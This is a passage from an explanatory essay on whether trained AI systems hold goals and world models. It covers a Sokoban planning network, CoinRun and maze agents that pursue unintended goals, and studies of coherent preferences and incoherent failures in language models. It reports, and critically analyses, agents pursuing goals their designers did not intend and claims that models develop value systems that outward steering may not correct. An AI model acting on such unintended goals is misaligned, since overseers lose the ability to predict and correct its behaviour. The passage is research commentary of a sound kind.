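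The plan grows as a pattern of weights copies activity in a "right" channel one square further to the right, and other patterns start a turn. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which travel back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger activity suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of weights in four more networks they trained separately.

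The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with these activity levels as its learned values. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, yet the activity levels do not record route length. The network usually takes the shorter route because a route that grows at a steady speed connects sooner. Knowing this, the researchers could make it take the longer of two routes. The network behaves as if it valued short routes, but no number inside it ranks routes by length, much as Shannon's program brings its queen out early without any rule for doing so.

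Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on what counts as representing an objective. It generates alternative routes and selects among them, but mainly by which route connects first and how strong the activity is. One could call that a score, or a mechanism that tends to produce good routes without scoring them.

The Sokoban network also fits the picture of separable parts only loosely. The weights that extend a route encode the fact that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. They are also larger for going straight than for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it cannot go straight. The same weights thus hold part of a world model and part of a preference.

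The positions of the targets, by contrast, are given in the picture that the network receives, so the same weights can plan routes to them when a new level puts them on different squares. But a user who wanted the boxes kept away from the targets could not specify that in the picture, and would have to retrain the network or edit its weights.

Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pacman, but they say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

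### A world model recovered from choices

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an experimenter can extract this model from the agent's policy. The proof applies to agents that take a goal as an input and keep their failure rate low across many goals, including goals with many steps. The model has to be more accurate as the goals become more complex and the agent performs better.

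The delivery robot's choices can reveal its model. Suppose it will try a sticky door 100 times, and must first press a blue or a red button. A user asks it to either press blue and have the door open at most k times, or press red and have it open more than k times. A robot that meets such goals as reliably as possible presses the button that goes with the more likely result. If the door opens three times in four, the robot presses red for every k up to 74 and blue from 75 upwards. Someone who tried every k would learn that the door opens about 75 times in 100, without looking inside the robot. If the robot tried the door just once, its choice would reveal only whether the door opens more than half the time.

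Ramsey's method also recovered beliefs from choices, but he had to work out the agent's desires as well. Here the experimenter supplies the goal and so already knows it. If the robot really pursues that goal, its choices cannot be due to a hidden preference for days when the door opens. Savage's probabilities were ambiguous because choices could reflect that kind of preference.

The theorem therefore supports one part of the classical picture, that an agent serving many goals needs knowledge that does not depend on any one of them. It leaves open whether the agent has a goal of its own, because the goal comes with each order. The theorem also does not cover agents trained for a single goal. Grimm and colleagues showed that such an agent can do well with a model that leaves out whatever its goal does not require.

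The theorem concerns the policy, the rule that links goals and situations to actions, so it also doesn't show that the model is a separate part. An enormous table with the right entry for every order would satisfy it as well as a robot with a map. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers still use "world model" loosely, for anything from a predictor of the next state to a model that generates future observations and actions together. Zhu also shows how a single network can handle both prediction and action.

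The requirement to do well on every goal is also too strong for real agents. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that for any suboptimal agent and any fixed limit on its failure rate, there is some combined goal on which the agent exceeds that limit. The paper instead considers goals about one particular transition, such as the sticky door. If an agent with a deterministic policy does well on a suitable set of these goals, its model of that transition must be accurate. A capable agent may therefore have a good model of some parts of its world and a poor one of others.

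### The coin and the cheese

The best-known evidence that a trained system can pursue the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes experiments in which the coin was always at the far right during training, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still got through the level skilfully, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end.

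This behaviour fits a machine that kept its abilities but had a different goal from the one its designers intended, but it also fits other descriptions. The agent might represent the end of the level and plan its way there, or it might have learned to run right and jump over whatever is in the way. In the second case, its skill at crossing the level and its tendency to go right are one habit, so nobody could keep the skill and change the destination. Moving the coin does not distinguish these possibilities.

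Changes to the training data had a large effect. In the 2021 experiments, the agent went for the coin more often as training included more levels with a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and then varied the coin's position within the last 20% of the level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level. A designer who knew which two cues always occurred together could separate them in training, but this is difficult to know in advance.

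Researchers have also looked for a goal inside a similar network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that when a "cheese vector", a pattern linked to the cheese, is subtracted from the network's internal activity, the mouse in many mazes moves as it would if there were no cheese. In a few mazes it does not, so hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete approximation of the edit's effect.

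An edit that works like hiding the cheese changes something closer to a belief than to a desire. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be erasing the office from its map rather than changing its destination from "office" to "kitchen". The network also has to output a move when the maze has no cheese, so other cues must determine where the mouse goes then. The cheese seems to be one influence among several on the mouse's route, and a researcher can weaken that influence without changing the others. This gives the researcher some control over the behaviour, but it doesn't locate an entry that stores the network's goal and could be overwritten with a different one.

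### Consistent preferences in language models

A language model's goal is harder to test because the model has no fixed target such as a coin. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a method close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, checking whether a model's stated preferences across many scenarios fit a consistent utility function. It reports that they fit better as models become more capable, and concludes that models develop value systems of their own and that adjusting their outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

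A good fit does not show that the model contains a utility function, for the reasons that Meacham and Weisberg gave about people. Greater capability could also have made models' answers more coherent by reducing errors, without strengthening any goal. Suppose a model always leans towards the same ranking of three outcomes, but in each comparison it independently gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability e. The three answers then form a circle with probability e(1 − e). An error rate of 20% produces circular answers in 16% of triples, and an error rate of 5% produces them in about 5%. The model with fewer errors looks far more coherent, even if both lean towards the same ranking.

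A model's stated preferences may also differ from how it acts. A model trained on human writing could repeat an opinion that is common in the text, and if the opinion is consistent, its answers will be too. *Utility Engineering* presents repeated opinions and coherent values as rival explanations, but consistent answers could come from either. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether the model's stated ranking also predicts its choices in tasks where nobody asks for its preferences.

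Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead ask whether capable models fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended or by taking actions that serve no goal. They split a model's errors into *bias*, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and *variance*, the part that changes between runs. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. In the invented examples below, the correct answer is 10 and a model tries four times.

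| Answers | Average squared error | From bias | From variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 10, 18, 10, 18 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 9, 13, 9, 13 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of a model's size varied between experiments, and they conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove the incoherence. This is some evidence against expecting failures to come mainly from the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, especially in long tasks, where such pursuit would be most dangerous according to the classical picture.

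However, incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise even as the model improves. The model in the last row of the table makes much smaller errors than the one above it, but a larger share of its error is random. Low total error with high incoherence may be safer than high error with low incoherence, or it may just mean that the model has learned the task and makes occasional mistakes.

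The measure also compares separate runs, so it does not show whether a system keeps the same goal within a single run. If the delivery robot chose a different wrong room each morning and took parcels there all day, it would score as highly incoherent, although it pursued a single goal throughout each day. A robot that misread the same label every morning would score as coherent, even though a new label would fix the error.
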